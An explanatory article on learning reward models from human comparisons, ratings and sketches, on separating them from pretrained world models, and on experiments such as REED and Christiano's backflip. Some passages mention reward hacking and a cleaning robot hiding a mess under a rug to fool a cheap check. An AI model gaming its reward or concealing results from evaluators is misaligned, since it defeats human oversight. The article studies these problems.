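# Learning reward models from human preferences on top of pretrained world models

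## What does it mean to add a learned reward to a pretrained world model?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a program that drives a car, learns to choose actions that maximize a numerical reward. For the game of Go, a programmer can write the reward in one line that gives a point for a win. Nobody has a satisfactory formula for driving considerately or cleaning an office properly, although most people can tell good from bad when they watch. Researchers therefore train a network, called a reward model, on human judgements and use its outputs as the reward. But human judgements take time to collect, and reinforcement learning usually needs a great many rewards.

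One response is to train a world model and a reward model separately. The designers first train the world model, a network that predicts what happens next, on recordings that contain no rewards or human judgements. They then ask people what they approve of and train the reward model on the answers. The agent chooses its actions by predicting their consequences with the world model and scoring those consequences with the reward model. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) splits the problem of making agents do what a user intends into learning a reward function from the user's feedback and then optimising it. A pretrained world model mostly changes how the agent optimises the reward, though it also affects what the designers can show the people giving feedback.

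### The parts, in order

In a simple racing game viewed from above, a car has to follow a winding road. The *state* is everything about the current situation that affects what happens next: the car's position, heading and speed, and the shape of the road nearby. An *action* is a setting of the steering, gas and brake. A *transition* is one step of the game, consisting of a state, the action taken and the state that follows. A *trajectory* is a sequence of transitions, and an *episode* is one complete run of the game. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The *return* of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, often with later rewards counting slightly less.

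The pipeline begins with recorded experience. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, used exactly this game. They let a random policy drive for 10,000 episodes and kept the images and the actions. One network learned to compress each image into 32 numbers. Another, with a memory of the preceding steps, took those numbers together with the action and produced a probability distribution over the next 32. Written with states, a world model of this kind estimates

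$$p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t),$$

the probability of each possible next state given the present state and the action. The recording itself contains the correct answer to every training question, namely the frame that came next, so nobody has to label anything.

The game awards points for covering new road. Ha and Schmidhuber used these points only to train a small controller with 867 parameters, and not to train the world model, which has roughly 4.8 million. The car then averaged 906 points over 100 random tracks, where 900 counts as solving the game. When the controller received only the compressed image, without the predictive network's memory, the car averaged 632 and wobbled through the sharper corners. So a model trained without any reward can learn much of what is needed to drive. The reward still came from the game's code, though, rather than from human judgments.

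Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, took the same game and the same kind of world model and put a learned reward in place of the built-in one. Their labels apply to single transitions. A transition is "good" if the car drives onto a new patch of road, "unsafe" if the car is off the road and "neutral" if it covers a patch it has visited before. The reward model estimates a probability for each category, and fixed values turn the probabilities into a reward:

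$$\hat{R} = 10\,p(\text{good}) + 0\,p(\text{neutral}) - 1\,p(\text{unsafe}).$$

This reward model takes as input the 32-number code plus the 256 numbers of the world model's memory, 288 in all, instead of the raw image's 12,288 colour values. It needs the memory because a single image does not reveal the whole state. In these experiments, a program simulated the user by consulting the game's true reward, so the experiments test the method under ideal answers and provide little evidence about human labellers.

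Other projects collect ratings, or ask people which of two short clips is better and convert the answers into rewards with a formula called the Bradley–Terry model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained agents from such comparisons with feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions, but it did not use a pretrained world model.

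The last step is to choose actions. The designers can train a policy on imagined trajectories, which are sequences of states that the world model generates. Or they can skip the stored policy and run a new search for good actions every few moments, which is called *model-predictive control*.

### One planning step

Suppose the car is approaching a left-hand bend, and the planner considers three action sequences of three steps each. For each sequence, the world model predicts the states that would follow and the reward model scores them. The numbers are invented, but they use the reward values of Reddy and colleagues.

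| Candidate | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Predicted return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full gas, straight on | 9.0 | 2.3 | −1.0 | 10.3 |
| Brake, then steer left | 6.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 24.0 |
| Stand still | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The 2.3 in the top row comes from a predicted state in which the car is partly over the edge. The reward model gives this state a 0.3 probability of being good and a 0.7 probability of being unsafe, so its reward is 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 1 = 2.3. One step later, the world model predicts that the car will be on the grass. Braking has the highest total, so the agent brakes, observes the car's actual position, discards the rest of the plan and searches again. If the planner had looked only one step ahead, it would have picked full gas, because 9.0 is more than 6.0. Even if the reward model scored each state correctly, it would be of little use for driving without something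 to predict the upcoming states.

In general the planner looks for the actions $a_0, \dots, a_H$ that maximise

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H} \hat{R}(\hat{s}_t, a_t),$$

where $\hat{s}_0$ is the present state, the world model predicts each later $\hat{s}_t$, and $H$ is the planning horizon. For the racing game Reddy and colleagues used a horizon of 50 steps and improved the candidate actions by gradient ascent, adjusting them little by little in whatever direction raised the predicted return. Cruder search can work too. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, had an agent collect apples in a three-dimensional arena. At each planning step it sampled 128 random trajectories of 100 steps from the world model, executed the first 50 actions of the best one and planned again.

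### Why the two halves come apart

Recorded driving shows that a car entering a bend at full speed ends up on the grass, but not whether anyone minds. If the owner wanted a rally car to cut across fields, the recorded transitions and the predicted states behind the table would still be correct. Only the labels and the resulting scores would change, and full gas might well score highest. Ice on the road, by contrast, would make the predictions wrong without changing people's views about grass.

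As Reddy and colleagues point out, the same world model can therefore support reward learning for any number of later tasks, so the original exploration, including any crashes, doesn't have to be repeated for each one. This holds as long as the dynamics stay the same and the recordings cover the states the new task involves.

Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) note in *World Models*, a survey of the field, that work on planning agents often defines a "world model" as a learned transition function coupled with a reward predictor, while other researchers use the term for a general-purpose simulator. In the two-stage pipeline, the world model consists of the transition function and any components that compress observations. The reward predictor is learned later from human preferences.

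The separation also helps locate faults. If the planner wrongly gave the top row of the table 27 points, the car would drive straight off the road. The reward model might have been trained without any labels on grass and scored it like asphalt. This is reward hacking, meaning behaviour that scores high on the learned reward but that people would not approve of. Or the world model might have wrongly predicted that the tyres would hold and the car would stay on the asphalt. This is model exploitation, where the high score depends on something that would not happen. The crash would look the same either way, but the remedy for reward hacking here is more labels, while the remedy for model exploitation is more driving data.

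Both faults become more likely under *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations seen in training and those met in use. A random driver seldom completes a fast, clean lap, so once a good planner starts to do so, it relies on predictions at speeds that the recordings barely cover. The reward model can also face distribution shift if people judged only slow, clumsy driving.

In *Unsupervised learning and AI control*, an essay on Arbital, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano advised against counting on a good enough world model to develop a goal such as "staying on the road", much as people understand it, without being taught. He argued partly that a system trained to reproduce human labels is easier to reason about. As it improves, it will reproduce the labels more accurately, including the labeller's mistakes. Nobody could say precisely what a system would come to treat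 as "good" without labels. He did expect future systems to develop concepts that let them learn the meaning of a new word quickly. The two-stage pipeline needs only roughly this ability. Pretraining may separate grass from asphalt, and human labels then attach a value to each.

### What is pretrained, and what is not

"Pretraining" in reinforcement learning can refer to quite different things, and the differences matter when someone claims that a method needs few labels.

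A pretrained world model is a predictor. Given a state and some proposed actions, it forecasts what will happen, but it does not choose actions on its own. Ha and Schmidhuber's random driver only gathered the training recordings, and the final controller did not need to copy any of its behavior.

Pretraining a policy by exploration teaches an agent behaviour before anyone states a task. The designers give the agent a built-in reward for something like novelty or influence over its surroundings. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes one such reward, empowerment, which measures how much information an agent's possible actions carry about its future state. Agents that maximise it learn to avoid walls and pick up keys without any external reward. A car trained this way might already be able to steer when it starts the real task, but the training would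 not give it a model for comparing the three plans in the table. Pretraining a policy is easy to confuse with pretraining a world model because an exploring agent is also a convenient source of recordings for training one.

Pretraining a reward model on other tasks carries over judgements about what is wanted. Amodei and colleagues suggest learning a penalty for side effects across many tasks, since a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture. They compare this with methods that transfer a learned dynamics model from task to task, the novelty being that the penalty is what transfers. If people supplied the judgements for the earlier tasks, then a small number of labels on the new one is not the whole human cost, and the earlier judgements belong in the count. (The same paper uses "reward pretraining" in yet another sense, for fixing the reward function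 before the agent starts to act so that the agent cannot influence it. The price is that the reward model can no longer learn from anything the agent does.)

### Semi-supervised reinforcement learning

Christiano posed the problem behind the pipeline in an informal 2016 essay on semi-supervised reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent sees its reward in every episode. In the semi-supervised version, it sees the reward in only some episodes. In the others, it acts and observes the consequences without seeing the reward.

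Amodei and colleagues, Christiano among them, drew heavily on that essay and generalised the problem slightly. In their version, the agent sees its reward on a small fraction of timesteps or episodes but is evaluated on the reward from all of them. This differs from the problem of rare rewards, as in a maze that gives a reward only at the exit, because every lap of the racing car has a true score, even though the agent doesn't see most of them. The simplest approach is to discard the unlabelled episodes and learn from the rest, but this will generally be very slow. The aim is to learn almost as quickly and robustly as if every episode had been labelled. The labelled episodes may be a random sample, or the agent may request the ones that would teach it most, which Amodei and colleagues thought was the more interesting case.

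Their motivation was oversight. Suppose the true objective for an office-cleaning robot is how satisfied the user would be after spending a few hours inspecting the result. Nobody will do that for every training episode. For illustration, if each inspection took three hours, inspecting 10,000 episodes would take 30,000 hours, but if 100 inspections were enough, they would take only 300. Unless they can reduce the number of inspections, designers fall back on signals that are easy to measure, such as whether any dirt is visible, and a robot can satisfy that one by pushing the mess under a rug. Semi-supervised learning promises to make it practical to train on the user's slower, more trustworthy judgement. The easily measured signals can still help predict that judgement, provided the agent also learns when they stop being reliable.

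Amodei and colleagues go further and suggest that the arrangement may encourage openness. An agent that rarely receives the detailed evaluation benefits from easily observed clues to its result, and if the agent hides a mess, the user's pleased reaction no longer indicates the real reward. This seems right if the detailed evaluation includes looking under the rug. If the evaluator misses the mess too, the agent no longer has this reason to leave it in view.

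The paper lists several approaches. An agent could learn to predict the reward and use the predictions on unlabelled episodes, perhaps requesting labels for the most informative events. It could use unlabelled transitions to refine its estimates of how much reward each state eventually leads to, or to improve a model of the environment. Combining reward prediction with model learning gives the pipeline described above, except for the order of the steps. Christiano's formulation mixes labelled and unlabelled episodes, whereas the two-stage method can collect the unlabelled ones first and finish training the world model before collecting any human judgments.

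Amodei and colleagues proposed experiments on this problem but reported no results. They would start with very simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, with the reward visible on a random 10% of episodes. Next would come Atari video games, where an agent might learn from a few direct rewards that the score on the screen is a good stand-in for the reward. Robots would follow. *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning* studied the problem in robot learning, because a reward in the real world may depend on things that are hard to measure, such as where objects are or how the user feels.

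Christiano's companion essay on Arbital, *Efficient feedback*, explains why labelling behaviour takes so much human effort. One labelled image collection can train any number of classifiers, but feedback on behaviour is harder to reuse. In his example, people rate a system's answers to questions. A new system gives different answers, and so does the same system as it improves, so the old ratings gradually stop applying and people must keep supplying new ones. He proposed training an evaluator to predict the ratings, in parallel with the system it evaluates, and carefully choosing which cases people judge. He also saw an advantage in comparisons over absolute scores, since the standard can rise with the system without anyone recalibrating a scale.

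Recorded transitions stay useful for longer than ratings. What the car did at a given speed on a given bend remains true whichever policy the designers train next, although a better policy may reach situations the recordings don't cover. Christiano also worried that the expense of feedback pushes people towards approaches with less human involvement, which he thought tend to be less safe.

### Two human costs

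The number of labels used in semi-supervised reinforcement learning doesn't include the human time spent collecting unlabelled data, which can be substantial. In the racing game it was close to zero, because a random program did the driving. But Rahtz and colleagues wanted an agent that would not fall off the edge of its arena, and they did not want to learn about the edge by sending a random agent over it, so they paid people to explore safely. Twenty contractors spent eight hours each, 160 person-hours in total, and produced about 15,000 trajectories for the world model. Judgements for the reward model took another 10 person-hours, about 6% of the total human time.

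If ten tasks could share that world model and each needed its own 10 hours of judgements, the average would fall to 26 hours per task, though this figure is calculated rather than measured.

Label counts are hard to compare because a label has no standard size. For Reddy and colleagues, a label is one category assigned to one transition. For Rahtz and colleagues, people used a mouse to draw a curve over a short clip, showing how good each moment was. They drew 700 curves, which yielded about 25,000 reward values, and either number could be taken as the size of the training set. Hours of human time are a safer basis for comparison where researchers report them, provided that hours spent judging are counted separately from hours spent collecting experience.

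## How do human judgements become a reward signal?

The planner in the racing game needs a numerical reward for every state the world model predicts, but a person who watches two clips of driving gives only an answer such as "the left one is better". To turn these answers into rewards, designers assume a formula for how people choose, then search for the rewards that make the collected answers most likely.

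### From a choice to a number

Take two trajectory segments, $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$, each a short stretch of observations $o$ and actions $a$. The reward model $\hat r$ assigns a reward to every step, and $\hat R(\sigma)$ is the total over the segment. Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, to turn the totals into the probability that a person prefers $\sigma^1$:

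$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \hat R(\sigma^1)}{\exp \hat R(\sigma^1) + \exp \hat R(\sigma^2)} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-(\hat R(\sigma^1) - \hat R(\sigma^2))\right)}, \qquad \hat R(\sigma) = \sum_t \hat r(o_t, a_t).$$

The form on the right contains only the difference between the totals. Equal totals give 50%, and the probability for the higher total approaches 100% as the gap widens. Elo ratings in chess similarly use the gap in points between two players to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

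*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) explains where the exponentials come from. Suppose a person perceives the value of each segment with some random error and picks whichever seems higher. If the errors follow a skewed bell curve called the Gumbel distribution, the result is the formula above. Other error distributions give different formulas, and the survey notes that some researchers criticise the standard choice.

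Training then works as it would for any classifier. The designers adjust the network to minimise the cross-entropy loss, which is small when the network gave a high probability to the answer that the person chose:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum \left( \mu(1) \log \hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] + \mu(2) \log \hat P[\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1] \right).$$

The sum runs over all labelled pairs, and $\mu(i)$ is 1 if the person chose segment $i$ and 0 if they chose the other.

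Suppose the reward model gives the three steps of one driving clip 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, a total of 2.0, and the steps of another clip 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, a total of 1.0. The predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is $1/(1+e^{-(2.0-1.0)})$, or 73%. The loss is $-\ln 0.73 = 0.31$ if the person prefers the first clip and $-\ln 0.27 = 1.31$ if they prefer the second. Training raises the first clip's total relative to the second's after the expected answer and lowers it after the unexpected one. The unexpected answer changes the network more, because the gradient of the loss with respect to the difference between the totals has a magnitude of 0.73, compared with 0.27 for the expected answer.

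The label pushes the predicted rewards for all three steps of a clip equally, because the person judged the clip as a whole. If the car took the bend well and then drifted, the label can't show which moment mattered. The network has to learn that from other pairs, where the car corners well without drifting.

When a person calls two clips equally good, Christiano and colleagues set $\mu$ to one half for each. In the example, a tie would give a loss of 0.81, the average of 0.31 and 1.31. The loss for a tie is lowest, at 0.69, when the totals are equal, so training on a tie moves the totals closer together. If the person can't tell which clip is better, Christiano and colleagues discard the pair. Kaufmann and colleagues mention researchers who offer no option for ties because they consider ties too rare to matter. That would have been a poor fit for the pendulum-balancing task, for which Christiano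 and colleagues told contractors to expect many ties because the pendulum would often have fallen over in both clips.

People also make mistakes even when the right answer is obvious. Under the unmodified formula, if the totals differ by 10 and someone picks the lower one, the loss is 10, so a few mistakes can badly distort the network. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random. Every answer then has a predicted probability of at least 5%, and the loss for a single label can't exceed 3.0.

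### What comparisons leave open

If two clips are equally long, adding 5 to the reward of every step raises both totals by the same amount. The predicted probabilities don't change, so no number of such comparisons can reveal the constant. A planner that compares action sequences of equal length doesn't need it, but the constant matters if the agent can end an episode early. With 5 extra points per step, the car gains by prolonging the episode, and with 5 fewer it may gain by crashing immediately. Christiano and colleagues shifted the predicted rewards to an average of zero and made episodes the same length from the agent's point of view. They made the second change for a different reason, because ending an episode when a robot falls over gives away part of the task.

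The scale of the rewards raises a similar problem. If a person always picks the clip with the higher total reward, doubling every reward changes none of the answers. Errors can reveal the scale. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people choose the better clip 73% of the time when the totals differ by 1 and 88% of the time when they differ by 2, so the error rate shows how large the difference is. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues proved in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) that unlimited answers with this kind of noise, about segments of every length, determine the reward of every transition that can occur. Noiseless answers leave more undetermined. Skalse and colleagues add that the result for noisy answers relies very heavily on the exact form of the noise, which nobody can count on with real people.

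Even when the assumed model of how labellers choose has the right form, a careful labeller with small rewards would give the same answers as a careless labeller with large ones. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that telling them apart requires calibration against a known reward. In practice, designers fix the scale. Because reinforcement learning is very sensitive to the size of rewards, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues rescaled their reward model's outputs to a standard deviation of 0.05 in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They found this value by trial.

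Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number does not change which plan is best, but changing their relative sizes can. Suppose people judging a car rank taking a bend fast and cleanly above taking it slowly, and taking it slowly above spinning off. Rewards of 10, 6 and 0 fit that ranking, and so do 10, 4 and 0. If the world model predicts that a fast approach succeeds half the time and ends in a spin otherwise, going fast is worth 5 on average. The car should then brake if the slow bend is worth 6, but not if it is worth 4. Skalse and colleagues found that a ranking alone is not enough to choose the best policy in environments where chance plays a part.

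Potential shaping is another change to the reward that comparisons of whole episodes can't rule out. For example, a designer could add a bonus when the car approaches a bend and subtract the same amount, adjusted for discounting, when it leaves, without changing the ranking of episodes or the best policy. Transitions that can't occur where the clips were recorded are a bigger problem, because the labels don't constrain their reward. If the designers move the agent somewhere with very different reachable states, its reward there depends mostly on how the network extrapolates.

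Demonstrations leave even more of the reward undetermined, at least when it is a weighted sum of known features. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons can narrow down such a reward further than demonstrations or corrections can. A demonstration shows only that one trajectory is at least as good as the others from the same starting state, whereas people can rank any two trajectories. This doesn't mean that a single comparison narrows down the reward more than a single demonstration does.

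### Using several reward models to estimate uncertainty

A prediction of 50% may mean that two clips are equally good, or that the network has never seen anything like them, in which case another label would be useful. Christiano and colleagues tried to distinguish these cases by training an ensemble of three reward models, each on its own random sample of the labels, drawn with replacement. The networks should make similar predictions where labels are plentiful, but where labels are scarce they might predict 90%, 50% and 10%. Christiano and colleagues put the three rewards on a common scale and gave the agent their average.

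Christiano and colleagues also used the disagreement between the networks to choose queries. They drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed and showed people the pairs on which the predictions varied most. In some tasks, this did worse than choosing pairs at random. Ibarz and colleagues tried the same method on Atari games and found that it brought no improvement and slowed down the training of the reward model. Christiano and colleagues called the method a crude approximation and would have preferred to estimate how useful each answer would be. Networks with the same design and overlapping labels can also make the same mistake, so they may agree even when they are wrong.

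### Ratings, categories and curves

Each comparison carries little information, and people can also give other kinds of label. The right-hand column below shows the most information a single label could carry. For the first three rows, this maximum is calculated, and a real label usually carries less.

| Label | What the person does | Most it can convey |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Picks the better of two clips | 1 bit |
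| Category | Sorts a transition into good, neutral or unsafe | 1.6 bits |
| Rating | Gives one clip a score from 1 to 10 | 3.3 bits |
| Reward sketch | Draws a curve over a clip | A value for every moment |

In the worked example, the model already expects one answer with 73% confidence, so the comparison yields about 0.84 bits. Ibarz and colleagues estimated that comparisons yield a few hundred bits per person per hour, which they considered inefficient. With so little information in each label, a reward model can easily give credit to the wrong thing. If the better clips all happened to come from a tree-lined stretch of road, the network might learn to reward trees.

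*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines a rating as a number from a fixed interval that a person gives to a single trajectory. Designers can train the reward model to match these numbers directly, so the ratings also set the scale of the reward. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, people find it very hard to judge clips consistently in isolation, whereas a comparison always gives them something to measure against. They also cite evidence that ratings and rankings of the same material can imply significantly different preferences, so the choice of label affects what the reward model learns as well as how fast it learns.

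Christiano and colleagues found that people could compare clips consistently much more easily than they could score them. They also tested perfect scores by training the reward model to match each clip's exact total reward, which a program supplied. In simulated robotics, predicting comparisons still worked much better, probably because the rewards varied so widely in size that matching them was hard. In Atari games, neither method was consistently better.

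Categorising is easier for people, who only have to recognise a kind of event. Because Reddy and colleagues attached a category to each transition, their reward model also didn't have to infer which moment in a clip the label referred to. But a category has no numerical value until somebody assigns one. With 10 for "good" and −1 for "unsafe", one new patch of road outweighs nine steps off the road. A labeller who thinks driving on the grass is far worse than that cannot express this. Judging single steps can also be tedious, and a step may be hard to interpret without the moments around it.

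*Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning* (Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2019) introduced reward sketches for teaching robots to handle objects, and Rahtz and colleagues later adopted them. The reward model learns from the sketched curves and then scores all the robot's old recordings, including those made for other tasks. The designers can then train a policy for the new task without running the robot again. This method also reuses old experience for a new goal, but without a world model.

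A sketch contains far more numbers than the other labels, about 36 on average for Rahtz and colleagues. But neighbouring points on a curve usually have similar values, so 36 of them give less information than 36 separate judgements. The person also has to judge continuously while watching and remember what the height of the curve means. None of these figures accounts for the time needed to give a label, which researchers have to measure with real people.

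### Learning from comparisons without a world model

In a collaboration between OpenAI and DeepMind, Christiano and colleagues used human comparisons to train agents that started with no model of their environment. Three processes ran at the same time. In the first, the agent acted in the environment while a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted its policy to raise the predicted reward. The second picked pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, from the agent's recent behaviour and sent them to a person to compare. The third kept retraining the reward models on the answers so far. No process had to wait for the others, so the agent kept practising while the person was deciding.

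People made comparisons most often at the start of training and less often later. In the robotics tasks, a quarter of the comparisons showed an untrained agent moving at random. The rest were spread over the training run because an improving agent keeps reaching states that nobody has judged. For Atari games, the designers blacked out the on-screen score because it would have revealed the reward.

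The robotics experiments covered eight tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, such as making a one-legged robot hop. With 700 human labels per task, the agents nearly matched agents trained on the true reward, though their training was less stable. Agents trained on 1,400 labels from a program instead of people did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. The researchers suspected that the learned reward gave credit for behaviour that usually leads to success, which makes learning easier. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient, depending on the task, except when training a four-legged robot called Ant. There, human labels were clearly better, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer a robot standing upright.

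Those instructions were quite specific. For the hopping robot, people were told to prefer the clip in which the robot's centre moved further to the right, and to use its height as a tiebreaker. So the robotics results mainly show that a few hundred comparisons can convey a goal that somebody has already put into words. The results with human labels also come from a single run per task, while those with the program's labels are averaged over five runs, and one of the researchers labelled the clips for two of the tasks.

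On seven Atari games, with 5,500 human labels each, the results were mixed. When the program supplied the labels, 3,300 were enough to match or come close to ordinary reinforcement learning on Pong and BeamRider. Agents approached that level more slowly on Seaquest and Qbert, and improved substantially on SpaceInvaders and Breakout but never reached it. Human labels usually worked as well as the same number of program labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer program labels. In Qbert, agents trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) describes the results more bluntly than the paper, saying that the system "failed to work at all" in Qbert and Breakout. In the driving game Enduro, agents trained on human labels did better than agents trained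 on the game's own score with the same kind of learning algorithm. The score rewards overtaking, which an agent rarely manages by chance, whereas people also rewarded getting closer to the car in front.

The best-known result is a backflip, for which no ready-made reward existed. The hopping robot learned to flip, land upright and repeat after 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, and the flip it produced was less elegant. With 800 labels, a two-legged running robot learned to move forward on one leg. With about 1,300, the Enduro car learned to stay level with other traffic, although changes of background confused it. The researchers gave these labels themselves and judged the results by watching them, so these cases are weak evidence of how well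 outsiders would have done.

Learning also fell short when all the labels came from the beginning of training. In Pong, some agents trained this way avoided losing points but never tried to score, so rallies continued indefinitely. Leike and colleagues explain that the reward model can overestimate the reward in situations the agent reaches only after labelling has stopped. A pretrained world model would not supply labels for those situations.

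Clip length also mattered. Rewards learned from single frames were much worse than those learned from the same number of clips. A longer clip gave the reward model more information than a short one, but less per frame. People needed a moment to understand even a short clip, so the designers chose roughly the length beyond which extra footage made judging take longer.

### How much human time, and how much practice

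In their introduction, Christiano and colleagues report that people gave between 15 minutes and five hours of feedback, but in their description of the experiments the range starts at 30 minutes. People took three to five seconds per answer, so 15 minutes is enough for 180 to 300 labels. That is fewer than in any of the human experiments for which the paper reports a count, so 30 minutes seems the safer lower figure. At the same rate, 5,500 labels would take 4.6 to 7.6 hours, which makes five hours a slightly favourable upper figure. Contractors also spent five minutes playing each Atari game before they judged it.

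Sources differ more on how much of the agent's behaviour people had to see. The abstract by Christiano and colleagues says less than 1% of the agent's interactions, both on arXiv and in the published conference version, but "about 0.1%" on the NeurIPS conference web page. Leike and colleagues also use the 0.1% figure. The two figures are compatible, but none of these sources explains the change. In an Atari run with 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips, people saw at most 275,000 of 50 million steps, or 0.55%. For the backflip, 900 pairs of 1.5-second clips add up to 45 minutes of footage from about 70 hours of experience, or roughly 1%. "Less than 1%", or about 1% for the backflip, therefore describes these experiments better than 0.1%.

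The agent needed far more experience than the people watched. At the clips' 15 steps per second, the 50 million steps used to learn one game amount to more than 900 hours of play, compared with about five hours of human work. This hardly matters in a simulator. Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 in computing and that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, and they argued that reducing the number of labels further would bring diminishing returns. That argument depends on inexpensive simulation. A physical robot would have to practise for 70 hours in real time to learn one backflip. Since the system has no separate model of how its body moves, the designers also couldn't plan a different trick just by attaching a new reward model.

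## Why might knowledge of the dynamics reduce the number of labels?

The backflipping robot might have needed far less than 70 hours of practice if it had started with a model of how its body moves. Whether it would also have needed fewer than 900 comparisons is less obvious, because recorded motion doesn't show what people want. But many reward functions fit any small set of comparisons, and training produces only one of them. Knowledge of the dynamics may make that one sensible after fewer comparisons.

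Researchers have tested this idea mainly on simulated robots. The DeepMind Control Suite includes tasks such as walking and running, and in Meta-World a robot arm does tasks such as pressing buttons and opening windows. Both come with a true reward. In almost all the experiments below, a program replaced the human labeler and chose between two clips by comparing their true rewards. Its labels contain no mistakes unless the researchers add them deliberately.

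Most of the experiments also start from PEBBLE (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021), which learns from comparisons through the Bradley–Terry model, much as Christiano and colleagues' method does. Later researchers added a component to PEBBLE and checked whether the agent did better with the same number of labels. None of them planned with a world model trained in advance. Any networks that learned the dynamics did so from the agent's own experience during training, so the results are only indirect evidence about the two-stage pipeline.

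### Features that predict the next state

The reward model scores each step from one state and one action, and its loss has no term for what the action led to. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, suspected that people judge actions by their outcomes. Braking too late before a bend and steering too hard on a wet straight are different actions in different states, but both can end in a spin. If the network's internal features reflect what happens next, they may be similar in both cases, in which case a label on one will also affect the reward predicted for the other.

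Their method is called REED, short for Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics. The first layers of the reward model turn a state and an action into a list of numbers, $z_t$. A few simple layers then use $z_t$ to predict a code for the next state, $\hat y_{t+1}$. Training compares this prediction with $y_{t+1}$, the code that the network computes from the state that actually followed:

$$\text{loss}_{\text{dynamics}} = -\cos(\hat y_{t+1},\, y_{t+1}).$$

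The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction, so a correct prediction gives the lowest loss. In the contrastive variant, the network is trained to pick the true next state from a batch of candidates. A final layer, trained on the comparisons with the usual cross-entropy loss, converts $z_t$ into a reward. Before each round of queries, the shared layers are trained on all the transitions the agent has experienced so far.

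Next-state prediction can use far more data than the comparisons provide. Fifty comparisons of 50-step clips cover at most 5,000 timesteps, whereas the two-legged walking robot goes through 500,000 timesteps during training.

The table below shows how PEBBLE performed with and without the contrastive version of REED. Each score is the agent's true reward divided by that of an agent trained on the true reward. Metcalf and colleagues averaged the scores over all of training and over ten runs, so a score reflects how fast the agent learned as well as its final skill, and can exceed 1.

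| Task | Method | 50 labels | 100 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | PEBBLE | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| | with REED | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Cheetah | PEBBLE | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| | with REED | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| Quadruped | PEBBLE | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| | with REED | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 1.1 |

In their abstract, Metcalf and colleagues claim that 50 labels achieve what existing approaches achieve with 500. This is true for the four-legged Quadruped. For Walker, REED needed 100 labels to overtake PEBBLE with 500. For Cheetah, even 200 weren't enough, so the saving there was less than 2.5-fold. The runs also varied a good deal. Twice in the table, REED did worse with 100 labels than with 50, and the extra labels are unlikely to be the reason. (The paper's main table has 0.31 instead of 0.83 for Quadruped with 50 labels, but this appears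 to be a misprint, because the abstract and the appendix both have 0.83.)

REED also changes the network's architecture so that it encodes the state and the action separately before combining them. To check whether this change alone explained the gains, Metcalf and colleagues tested the new network without next-state prediction. On Quadruped with 500 labels, averaged over six kinds of simulated judge, PEBBLE scored 0.55 with the old network, 0.61 with the new one and 0.97 when the new one was also trained to predict the next state. Next-state prediction therefore accounts for most of the gain on this walking task.

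Knowledge of the dynamics doesn't reduce the number of labels needed in Meta-World. On the button-pressing task with 2,500 labels, the old network scored 0.35, the new network 0.53, and the full method, which adds next-state prediction to the new network, 0.47. Across two Meta-World tasks and four label counts, the new network did better without next-state prediction in six of the eight cases. Metcalf and colleagues concluded that the architecture makes no meaningful difference, but their figures support this only for the walking robots.

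Another possibility is that any extra training on unlabelled data would have helped. For agents that see only images, Metcalf and colleagues replaced next-state prediction with matching each image to an altered copy of itself, a task that involves no dynamics. With 50 labels on Walker, image matching scored 0.06, no better than PEBBLE alone, and next-state prediction with the same type of loss scored 0.18. On Quadruped with 500 labels, image matching raised the score from 0.23 to 0.68, and next-state prediction raised it to 0.71. So when labels were plentiful, most of the benefit on Quadruped was available without any knowledge of the dynamics. Next-state prediction had a larger advantage over image matching on Walker, where there were fewer labels.

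Next-state prediction can also produce useless representations. In Meta-World, consecutive observations look very similar because the arm moves slowly. The version of REED with the cosine loss often minimised that loss by giving every state the same code, which is perfectly predictable but can't be used to judge states. The contrastive version was more robust because it has to pick out the true next state, which is impossible when all codes are identical.

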